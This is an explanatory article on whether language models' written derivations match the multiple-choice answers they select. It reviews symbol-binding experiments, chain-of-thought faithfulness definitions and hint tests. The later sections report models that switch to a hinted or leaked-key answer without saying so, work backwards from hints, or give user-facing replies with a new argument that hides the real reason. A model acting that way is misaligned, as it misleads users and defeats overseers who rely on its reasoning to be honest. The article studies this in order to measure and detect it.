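# Whether a language model's written derivation matches the answer it selects in multiple-choice technical reasoning

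## What it means for a derivation and an answer to disagree

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. When it takes a multiple-choice test in physics, engineering or another technical subject, it usually writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it chooses an option. The derivation is the part of this working that works out a number, an expression or a conclusion. The final answer is the letter or value that the model gives at the end, which is what a grader scores. A response contains a derivation-answer mismatch when the final answer differs from the derivation's conclusion.

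A mismatch loses the model a mark, and it also matters because people read chains of thought to find out how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers and estimated that 217 of them depend on the written reasoning accurately describing what happens inside the model. That assumption needs checking if a model can derive the right value and then select a different answer.

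Take a question from introductory electronics. A 20 microfarad capacitor sits at 300 V. How much energy does it store? The formula is E = ½CV², so

E = ½ × (20 × 10⁻⁶ F) × (300 V)² = 0.9 J

The options are A 0.9 mJ, B 1.8 J, C 0.9 J and D 3 mJ. Each wrong option matches a common mistake. Forgetting the ½ gives 1.8 J, forgetting to square the voltage gives 3 mJ, and 0.9 mJ has the right digits but the wrong unit. Suppose a model writes a correct derivation that reaches 0.9 J, but the recorded answer is A.

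### How a model gets from question to answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. It produces the answer letter at the end in the same way as the algebra before it.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) puts the procedure into a formula. For a question q, reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ and an answer a, the probability of one particular response comes down to

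P(s₁, …, sₙ, a | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | s₁, q) × … × P(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q)

The last factor matters most here because it includes both the reasoning steps and the question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same process in two stages, where the model samples a chain from the prompt and then samples an answer from the prompt and the chain together. The model can therefore draw the letter from its derivation, the question, or a mixture of the two, and nothing in the procedure forces the letter to match the derivation's conclusion.

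Asking a model to reason before it answers goes back to January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. This is decent evidence that the written steps helped on average, but it doesn't establish what happened in any single response.

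Four of the five arithmetic tests that Wei and colleagues used asked for a number. The fifth was multiple choice, so its worked examples needed an extra step, choosing the option that matches the result. One example calculates that typing the numbers from 1 to 500 takes 1392 keystrokes, then gives the answer as (b). The capacitor response has the same extra step, and its error appears to occur there.

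In 2022, models wrote their reasoning as part of the reply. Many current models write it beforehand in a separate channel, as text called a thinking trace. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that the model emits a marker that opens the reasoning channel, writes ordinary text, and emits another marker before the final reply. Software then sends the trace and the reply to different places.

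According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, customers never receive a Claude model's raw reasoning trace. They get at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with raw reasoning hidden and summaries available on request. Someone outside these companies who looks for mismatches is therefore often comparing the final answer with a summary, or with a second derivation that the model wrote in its reply after finishing the trace. An error in the summary could look like a mismatch between the model's own reasoning and its answer.

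### Four combinations of right and wrong

A derivation can be right or wrong, and so can an answer. For the capacitor, the combinations look like this:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Derivation right** | Reaches 0.9 J, answers C | Reaches 0.9 J, answers A |
| **Derivation wrong** | Forgets the ½, reaches 1.8 J, answers C | Forgets the ½, reaches 1.8 J, answers B |

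An ordinary test score records only the selected answer. Researchers who also grade the reasoning find some correct derivations followed by wrong answers. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the quality of written arguments, lists this combination as one way for a response to score well and still be wrong. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied conversations in which a user pushes for a wrong letter, and the model gives a wrong letter even though its written reasoning reaches the right answer. In about 84% of these cases, the model's probabilities just before the letter still favored the correct one, so it is hard to argue that the model had lost the answer by then.

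Wrong derivations with right answers are harder to count, because the count depends on what qualifies as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the model made the error in an exploratory branch or corrected it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Similarly, Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers from one of Google's models in 2022 and found sound reasoning behind 48.

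They also read 50 wrong answers, and in 46% of them the reasoning was almost correct, with a minor fault such as a calculator error, a missing step or a "symbol mapping error". The questions had no answer options, so "symbol mapping error" can't mean choosing the wrong option letter.

The table sorts responses by correctness, which is not quite the same as sorting them by mismatch. A model that derives 1.8 J and answers D gets both the derivation and the answer wrong, and the two also disagree. If a model instead makes two errors that cancel, derives 0.9 J and answers C, its derivation is flawed but still matches its answer.

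### Correctness, consistency and faithfulness

Correctness means that the final answer matches the true one. Consistency means that the final answer matches the derivation's conclusion, and a reader can judge this from the text without knowing any physics. Faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, which no one can judge from the text alone.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the model's decision. They break this into four conditions. Each step should matter to the conclusion, so that replacing a step with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning. The reasoning should state every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound by normal standards of logic. They relax the last condition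 because a model can itself reason badly, and a faithful record would then show bad reasoning. But they also call all four conditions jointly necessary, which seems inconsistent with relaxing the last one. They also don't require a faithful chain to spell out every internal computation.

The three properties come apart in practice:

- **Correct but inconsistent.** Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right total.
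- **Consistent but unfaithful.** In another of their cases, the prompt for a trigonometry problem includes the hint that the answer is 4. The model writes a derivation that ends in 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 in order to land there.
- **Faithful but incorrect.** A model that has learned the capacitor formula without the ½ computes 1.8 J and answers B because of that computation. Its reasoning is an honest record of a mistake.

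A derivation can also arguably be faithful even when it disagrees with the selected answer. If the derivation really did produce 0.9 J and the model then matched that value to the wrong letter, the written reasoning accurately describes every step except the last.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should not act in a way that contradicts a completed reasoning process (consistency) and that its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that drives its behavior (faithfulness). A reader with the full text of a response can check its consistency, but checking its faithfulness requires other evidence.

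### Four ways to end up with an A

So why might the records show A for the capacitor question? There are at least four possible causes.

The model may have linked its value of 0.9 J to the wrong letter by choosing the first option that contained the digits 0.9. Linking an option's content to its label is called symbol binding, and researchers have tested it directly.

Or the model may have leaned towards A from the start, perhaps because it favors the first option, and written a derivation that did not affect its choice. This would be a form of post-hoc reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, defined as reasoning produced after the conclusion "has already been guaranteed". One usually expects such reasoning to support the chosen answer, but here it would not have done so.

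The model may also have learned A in training, for instance from a copy of the question with a faulty answer key.

The last possibility is that the model never chose A. Suppose its reply ends, "A capacitor at this voltage stores 0.9 J, so the answer is C." The model is right, but a grading program that takes the first capital letter between A and D will mistakenly record the "A" from "A capacitor".

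Reading the full reply is often enough to catch a grading error. The other three causes can all produce the same text, such as a correct derivation followed by "Answer: A". Reading more closely doesn't help distinguish them, because they differ in how the model came to produce the letter.

A model's comments about its own mistake may not explain why its derivation and answer disagree. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a response in which the model repeatedly calculated an area as 24 but gave 48 as its final answer, writing along the way, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Training had rewarded 48 because of a wrong label, and when Anthropic traced the answer through the model's internal activations, it found that a feature for saying 48 was already active while the model was reading the problem. The training data and activations are evidence that the model had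 learned to answer 48, though its written response alone suggested a slip.

### Two causal pictures

Much of the disagreement about mismatches comes down to which of these diagrams describes the model:

```
Without a direct path:   question ──> reasoning ──> answer

With a direct path:      question ──> reasoning ──> answer
                            │                         ▲
                            └─────────────────────────┘
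```

A question can affect a model's answer indirectly, by changing the written reasoning, or directly, without going through that reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) calls these the indirect and direct effects, terms it takes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. The direct path is always available to an ordinary language model because the question remains in its input while it writes the answer, but researchers can measure how much the model uses that path.

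Some of them treat any use of it as a failure. *CASE* (2026) defines a decision as faithful only if the instruction influences the answer solely through the chain of thought. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
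- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

They note that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone", because testing it requires altering the chain and observing the effect. Their motivating example is a good reason for this strictness. A model changes its answer to match a misleading hint, while its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

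Still, the completeness test seems too strict for multiple-choice questions. If a derivation ends in "0.9 J", the model has to look back at the options in the question to find the matching letter. Shuffling the options changes the right letter but not the derivation. A model that does everything properly would therefore fail the test unless it also wrote out which option matched.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more general objection in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, pointing out that on an easy question the model may work out the answer internally before it writes anything. The reasoning and the answer then both come from the same computation, so the text can be an accurate account even though the answer doesn't depend on it. The capacitor question may well be easy enough for this. But when a calculation has more sequential steps than the model can do in one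 pass, it has to go through the written tokens. Even preventing the model from reaching an answer without the text wouldn't guarantee faithfulness, since a model could in principle hide a second message in the wording of its reasoning.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava make a related distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning. Any short verbal account leaves out some of what happened inside the model. They found that many chains of thought that a common test had flagged as unfaithful for omitting a hint were faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models.

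The direct path is harmless if it carries only the list of options. But if it carries a preference for option A that overrides the derivation, then the derivation is not the reason for the answer, even if its physics is good.

### Where the views part

There are three main views of what a mismatch shows. The first is that the model follows its derivation but makes a mistake at the last step, when it converts a value into a letter. The second is that something other than the derivation determines the answer, such as an early preference for one option or a learned response. The third is that many apparent mismatches come from faulty grading or faulty questions.

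The papers differ on how often mismatches occur and under what conditions, whether editing the derivation changes the answer, whether the answer is determined before or after the model writes the reasoning, and how training that rewards only the final answer affects the match.

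## The view that the derivation works and the last step slips

A short-answer version of the capacitor question ends when the model reaches 0.9 J. The multiple-choice version also requires the model to find the matching letter, and according to the last-step view, the model makes its mistake at this step, after a sound derivation. If so, the wrong letter is a clerical error, and a reader can still trust the derivation.

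Researchers can test this view by giving a model the same problems with and without answer options. If the view is right, the model's reasoning should be about equally good both times, but it should lose marks when it has to select an option.

### The same problems in three formats

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They took 300 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, a standard test, and wrote each one in short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false form. In late 2024 they gave the problems to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Google's Gemma 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All five are weak by the standards of late 2026. A program scored the selections by matching text. People graded the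 reasoning and accepted it only if every step was right.

One problem asks how many yellow cars a rink has. The answer is 23, and the options are 41.0, 27.6, 24.15, 1350.0 and "Something else". Two of the wrong numbers are close to 23 (20% and 5% too high), so a model that calculates carelessly can easily get a result near them. Song and colleagues ended every five-option question with "Something else" but varied where the right answer went. It could be in any of the five positions in one arrangement, was always a listed number in another, and was always "Something else" in a third, as in the rink problem.

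When "Something else" was always the correct option, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.00% of the problems but selected the correct option on only 16.67%. It scored 79.60% on the short-answer versions, so the options hardly affected its reasoning. GPT-4o did not show this gap, scoring 92.67% for reasoning and 97.67% for selection.

These percentages are separate averages, so they don't directly give the number of responses that combined right reasoning with a wrong selection. They do put a limit on it. Let R mean that the reasoning is right and S that the selection is right. Then

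P(R and not S) = P(R) − P(R and S)

The overlap between R and S can't be larger than S itself, so

P(R and not S) ≥ P(R) − P(S)

GPT-3.5 followed a sound derivation with a wrong selection on at least 63.33% of the problems (80.00% − 16.67%), or 190 of 300. That is at least 79% of its sound derivations.

For GPT-4o the subtraction gives −5%, so the share of such responses could be zero. It is at most 2.33%, the share of problems on which GPT-4o selected a wrong option. The negative result also shows that GPT-4o selected "Something else" after flawed reasoning on at least 5% of the problems. This can easily happen because a wrong result usually isn't among the listed options either.

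The same subtraction works for every model and arrangement. This table gives the minimum percentage of problems with right reasoning and a wrong selection:

| Model | Right answer in any position | Right answer always a listed number | Right answer always "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.3 | 0 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 | 3.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.5 | 0 | 52.0 |
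| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.3 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

A zero means only that the averages don't prove any mismatches; there may still have been some. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B have very large gaps when they must reject every listed number, and small or unprovable ones when the right number is listed. When the right answer could be in any position, "Something else" was correct on a fifth of the problems, which is enough to explain nearly all of the gap for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. So the 63% mostly reflects failures to choose "Something else" when the right number isn't listed, and is little evidence of mixing up letters.

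Llama 3.2 1B looks like a different case. Even when the options always included the right number, it selected correctly on only 10.67% of the problems, below the 20% expected from picking one of five options at random. It may often have given no letter that the program could recognize.

Song and colleagues' eleven-option versions of the questions, which always include the right number, give better evidence for the view. GPT-3.5's reasoning score barely changed (80.67% with five options, 79.00% with eleven), but its selection score fell from 83.67% to 71.67%. The minimum rate of right reasoning with a wrong selection rose to 7.3% for GPT-3.5, 8.0% for Llama 3 8B and 10.0% for Gemma 7B, but stayed at about 2% for GPT-4o. Some of the fall in selection scores is probably due to fewer lucky matches, because a model with a slightly wrong result can pick the nearest number from a short list and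 be right. But luck can't explain the minimum rates, because they count only sound derivations.

GPT-3.5 also had trouble with 300 deduction puzzles about where people had carried objects, even though the puzzles involve no arithmetic. When the right place was always among the answer choices, at least 22% of its responses contained correct reasoning but a wrong selection.

Three students hand-graded separate subsets of the outputs and the lead author spot-checked them, so there is no measure of how often two graders would have agreed. A lenient grader could produce a gap of 2 or 4 points but is unlikely to produce one of 63.

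### What went wrong in the selections

Song and colleagues read the failed outputs and sorted them into types. Three of the types begin with correct reasoning:

- The model calculates correctly but picks the wrong option because it mishandles a decimal point or a unit. In the capacitor question, choosing 0.9 mJ would be an error of this type.
- The model won't accept "Something else". It recalculates again and again to try to match a listed number, and often settles for the nearest one.
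- The model finishes its reasoning and never selects an option.

Among Llama 3 8B's incorrect outputs, meaning those with wrong reasoning, a wrong selection or both, about 9% were decimal and unit errors and about 14% were refusals to select "Something else". For Gemma 7B, these refusals made up about 29% of incorrect outputs. Between a third and a half of Llama 3 8B's outputs were incorrect, so decimal and unit errors affected roughly 3 to 5% of all its outputs.

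The shares are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. By the calculation above, at least 43% of Llama 3 8B's failures must have combined correct reasoning with a wrong selection, but 9% and 14% add up to only 23%. The rest would have to be responses with no selection, which Song and colleagues describe as mainly a GPT-4o problem. I would therefore treat the types as a useful list of what can go wrong, but I wouldn't rely on the percentages.

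A model that derives 23 but selects 24.15 instead of "Something else" has apparently put more weight on the assumption that the answer must be on the list than on its own result. This is a different error from confusing one letter with another. The unusual phrase was part of the problem on the five-option questions, where GPT-3.5's selection score rose from 16.67% to 32.33% when the last option read "None of the above" instead. With eleven options, the new wording made almost no difference.

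The order of the text matters in the true/false questions. Gemma 7B reasoned correctly on 45.67% of the questions that proposed a wrong number but correctly answered "False" on only 10.00%. The models tended to write "True" or "False" before solving the problem, and in those cases a wrong selection can't be a last-step failure, because the model hadn't yet derived a result to miscopy. When the prompt told Gemma 7B to solve the problem first, its selection score rose to 65.00%, above its reasoning score of 57.00%.

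### From an option to its letter

Symbol binding can fail even when a question requires no calculation. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, coined the term and showed that some models barely had the ability. They asked GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it favored A, pizza. When they reversed the order, it still favored A, which was now French beans.

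To measure this, they presented each question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model chooses its most common answer, judged by content rather than letter. A model that always chooses the same content scores 100%, while one that always chooses A scores 25%, because each option is labelled A in a quarter of the orders. On 100 elementary science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code, was far more stable, and GPT-3 itself did about half as well as Codex.

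The ability to match answers to their letters made a large difference to test scores. On the full set of science questions, GPT-3 got up to 57.4% right when Robinson and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer, but only 41.4% when it had to produce a letter. Codex's score rose from 65.6% with the first method to 83.0% with the second. So a multiple-choice format can understate how many questions a model can answer if it matches letters poorly, while a model that matches them well can benefit from seeing the options together.

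But an unstable answer doesn't always mean a binding failure, because a model that can't solve the question may also change its choice when the options are reordered. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, avoided this problem by using questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested always wrote "yellow" correctly. A few still chose the wrong letter, so they must have failed at the multiple-choice format.

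They also followed one model, Olmo 7B, through its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, it went from picking letters almost at random on the color questions to picking the right one almost every time, while it still did poorly on harder tests. This is good evidence that symbol binding is a separate skill, which a model can have or lack regardless of how well it knows the subject.

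Next they looked at where in the model the letter comes from. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. Wiegreffe and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They ran a question with the right option at A, and the model answered A.
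2. They ran the same question with the right option at B, and the model answered B.
3. They repeated the run from step 1, but replaced the activations of one layer, at the last token, with those from step 2.
4. They did this for each layer in turn and checked when the answer switched from A to B.

In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. The result changed when the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. Partway through its layers, the model favoured A, B, C or D, even though these weren't in the prompt, and it switched to the right label only at layer 29. The model seems to have found the right option before identifying its label.

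In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested that idea directly on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, using similar color questions and 2,365 school science questions. They mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. They trained the probes to identify which of the four options the model had chosen, using activations from the line break after the last option and from the text "Answer: (" just before the letter.

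The probes could identify the winning option from the middle layers at the line break, but only from the late layers at the answer text. Because A normally comes first and B second, a probe that seems to detect the letter might be detecting the position. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, kept the options in place, and applied the same probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still predicted the winning option's position but not its new letter. Later, close to the answer, they could predict the new letter but no longer the position.

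A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also ran patching experiments. They paired each prompt with an altered one, in which either the right option had a different letter or the right content had moved to a different place. During the run on the altered prompt, they replaced only the part of the activations that the probe reads with the corresponding part from the original run. They measured the effect on the original letter like this, where each term is the strength of the model's preference for that letter:

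effect = (patched run − altered run) / (original run − altered run)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The effect was negligible at the line break, even though the probes could decode the winner there. It rose sharply to above 1 at the opening bracket right before the letter. So the signal is present at the line break, but it doesn't on its own control which letter comes out.

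Something else in the earlier text does seem to influence the answer. Wong and colleagues trained another probe to read, after each option, whether that option was the right one. In the prompts with changed letters, they moved the "right" signal to whichever option had the original letter, which recovered 87% of the original preference in Llama and 45% in Qwen. They take this as a sign that the signal is partly tied to the letter. But a signal that only marked an option as right would have the same effect, because the model would choose that option and then give its letter.

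Together these experiments are decent evidence that small models choose an option and then look up its letter. A sound choice could turn into a wrong letter between those two stages. Wong and colleagues did not set out to observe this error, and they leave open how much of the known trouble with multiple choice comes from binding options to letters rather than from other causes, such as missing knowledge.

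### What carries over to a long derivation

All of the models in the patching experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer and answered without a chain of thought. Wong and colleagues warn that models may use other strategies when they write out their reasoning. A model that answers immediately has to choose an option while it reads the list, whereas a model that works through the capacitor question reads the options first, derives 0.9 J perhaps hundreds of tokens later, and only then has to choose a letter.

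Even so, the color questions resemble the end of a derivation fairly closely. Once the model has written "0.9 J", the answer is in the text, just as "yellow" is in the text about corn, and the model only has to find the matching option. This step is still necessary in larger models and longer responses. A model can also write the step out, as in "0.9 J, which is option C", so that a reader can check it.

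But the comparison is also evidence against the last-step view. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested were perfect or nearly perfect on the color questions, and those were small models from 2024. If finding an exact match is that easy, a current model should very rarely derive 0.9 J and then pick the wrong letter when "0.9 J" is one of the options. Slips should occur mainly when the match isn't exact, because the option uses another unit, the model has rounded differently, or the right value isn't listed. The older models in the GSM8K study also struggled in those cases.

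### Slips in physics and engineering tests

Most published error analyses don't show whether newer models make such slips in technical work, because their categories don't separate a mistake in the final step from a mistake in calculation. In *PRL-Bench* (2026), a test based on physics research, graders give each failure one label: a conceptual error, a derivation error, a calculation error or an incomplete answer. A response that derives the right expression and then reports a different one doesn't clearly fit any of these. *PhysElite* (2026), which uses olympiad-level physics problems, puts unit conversions in the same category as arithmetic mistakes. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) has a category for unit and rounding errors and gives the example of 0.003839 N in place of 0.003827 N, but that difference could just as well arise in the middle of a calculation.

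*The Answer Is Not the Argument* provides evidence against the last-step view, but its labeling rules make that evidence less decisive. Three frontier models wrote 237 solutions to hard physics questions, and all 83 solutions with a wrong answer also contained a reasoning error. However, a false statement about the solution's own earlier steps counted as a reasoning error, so the 83 would include any solution that derived one value and misreported it in the last line. The questions also had no answer options, so the models could not pick the wrong letter, though they could still make mistakes with units or rounding.

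In engineering, the results at first seem to support this view. For *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 templates that generate engineering problems along with every intermediate value in the solution, so they can check how much of the right derivation appears in a response whose final answer is wrong. An updated version from October 2026 reports results for eleven models. Among the four weakest, up to 25% of the wrong answers came with every value the solution requires. For Claude Sonnet 5, most of the wrong answers did, but it made so few errors that this amounts to a few dozen responses at most.

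The required values normally include the final one, so these responses had stated the right result somewhere, or something very close to it. An intermediate value counts if it is within 0.5% of the true one, but the final answer usually has to be within about 0.2%. A response that is 0.4% off throughout can therefore pass on every value and fail on the answer, even though its derivation and answer agree.

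Rounding accounts for some of the failures. The check marked 126 answers from the five best models as simply wrong, and 38 of those were within 0.2% of the target but didn't have the digits the question asked for. Another 71 responses from these models had no readable final answer. The check may have missed some unit slips, because it accepts a number that differs from the target by a standard unit factor, such as 1,000 for meters and millimeters.

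Gull and colleagues also had engineers read 137 wrong answers from four of the models. For three of the four, the engineers attributed most of the errors to calculation slips. This supports the broad idea that models often use the right method but get details wrong. It isn't evidence that the derivation and the selected answer disagree, though, because a calculation slip usually carries through to the answer.

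Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to a direct count in *PHYSICS*, a set of problems from physics PhD qualifying exams. In their October 2026 update, they analyzed 173 wrong answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-ranked model. In 28 of them (16.2%), the physics was correct but the final answer was not. They call this "answer-form mismatch", and it was as common as calculation errors. The 28 answers came from 22 of the 794 test problems, just under 3%.

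This is the best support for the last-step view in recent technical work, but it should be given less weight for three reasons. First, the category covers answers that give a description instead of a formula, leave out a quantity, or conflict with each other. Only the conflicting ones are clearly mismatches in the sense used here, and Zhao and colleagues don't say how many there were. Second, they chose the 173 answers because the errors were easy to identify, so the 16.2% figure may not hold for the model's other failures. Third, the questions had no answer options, so none of these errors can be a failure to find the right letter.

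Their example is a problem about neutrinos from a particle beam, which asks for the minimum and maximum momentum the neutrinos can have. The model correctly derives a minimum of about 10 keV/c. It then calls the minimum "effectively 0" in this context and writes, "I will report the value close to 0." Its final answer gives the minimum as about 0 GeV/c, with 10 keV/c in brackets, and the grading rules reject an answer that hedges between two values. It is hard to call this a slip, because the model had derived the right value and then chose to lead with a different one. Rounding to zero isn't absurd, though, since the minimum is 0.00001 GeV/c and the maximum is 85.3 GeV/c.

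## The view that something other than the derivation decides the answer

The neutrino response is easier to explain if the derivation never determined the answer. On this second view, something else did, such as a suggestion in the prompt, a preference for one position in the list of options, or an instruction to reach a particular result.

When something else decides the answer, the derivation may or may not match it. Suppose the capacitor question comes with a note that a professor believes the answer is A, 0.9 mJ. The model might adjust its working to reach 0.9 mJ, for instance by mishandling the microfarads, or it might correctly derive 0.9 J and answer A anyway. Only the second response contains a derivation-answer mismatch. A reader who doesn't redo the physics won't notice the error in the first. Most of the experiments on this view look for influences that the text leaves out and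 don't record which value the derivation reached, so they can't distinguish the two responses.

### Biased prompts in 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported the early experiments in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favored a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

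*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains why people took this experiment as evidence of a direct path from question to answer. The experiment compares similar prompts that differ in one biasing feature. The feature affects the answer, but no chain of thought mentions it, so the reasoning stays roughly constant while the answer changes.

This evidence is only rough, because a model that writes a detailed argument for B has changed its text as well as its answer, and the bias may have affected the answer through that text. The result shows that the written reasons left out something that influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the model ignored those reasons.

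### The hint test

Researchers have since turned the idea into a fairly standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is then

acknowledgment rate = (cases that moved to the hint and acknowledge it) / (all cases that moved to the hint)

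This measures only how often the text mentions one influence that the researchers planted, though papers often call it a faithfulness rate. The rate is undefined for a model that ignores every hint, because the denominator is then zero.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study from DeepLearning.AI, the hints took six forms. Some were innocent, such as a user's tentative guess or a symbol that marked the desired answer in worked examples. Others were improper, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and giving it the answer. As judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chain of thought referred to the hint in 25% of the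 relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 300 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. Every hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Averaged over the six hint types, the hints moved the answer to that option in 20.2% of trials for the most resistant model and 44.6% for the least resistant. DeepSeek-R1 got 86.9% of the questions right without hints, yet it moved to the wrong option in 41.2% of trials. One added sentence was therefore often enough to change an answer that the model could otherwise get right.

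When the answer did change, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint more often than in the Anthropic study. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, the rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons but didn't test them separately: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

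The judging method makes a large difference, even on identical responses. Young scored responses to the five text hints in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any response with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of a professor's opinion, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel (%) |
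|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the prompt lists it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every chain of thought that the professor's opinion affected mentions it, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as relying on it. A model can write that the professor favors A, give some physics, and then answer A. Whether that counts as an admission depends on the judge, so the figures of 25%, 39% and 75% are not fixed properties of a model.

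### What the reply leaves out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the thinking trace with the reply that the user sees. He took 10,506 responses in which the same 12 models had followed a wrong hint, and searched both texts for keywords such as "professor", "metadata" and "grader":

| | Keyword in reply | No keyword in reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword in trace** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
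| **No keyword in trace** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The 55.4% measures disclosure by keyword, not how often two results contradict each other. It includes cases where the trace contains "the professor thinks A, and I agree" and the reply is "A", even though both give the same answer.

The figure probably also overstates concealment. The models with the highest rates usually replied with a bare letter, which can't contain a keyword but is a reasonable response to Young's instruction to select exactly one answer. The keywords also include ordinary words like "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", so a trace about the capacitor that mentioned a "voltage source" would count as acknowledging a metadata hint. Such false matches are much more likely in a trace of several thousand words than in a one-letter reply. Young describes keyword matching as conservative, but only because it misses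 paraphrases.

Young also read more than 60 of the responses, which bear more directly on mismatches. In one, Step-3.5-Flash answers an anatomy question about the airways. In its trace, the model correctly reasons that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, and notes "that would make answer A correct". But the prompt contains an answer key that gives C, so the model ends its trace with "I'll go with C" and replies with just "C".

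This is a real mismatch between derivation and answer. The model's anatomical reasoning led to A, but it selected C, clearly because of the answer key. The trace includes the model's exact reason for abandoning its own conclusion, so anyone who could read it would understand the answer. A user who saw only the reply would not know that the model had worked out something else.

The reply can even hide a mismatch by giving a new argument. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave medical reasons for B, but the prompt favored D. The reply then argued for D on the grounds that diabetes makes patients produce more urine, which dilutes the minerals that would otherwise encrust the catheter. That argument doesn't appear in the trace, so a grader who compared the answer only with the reply would miss the mismatch.

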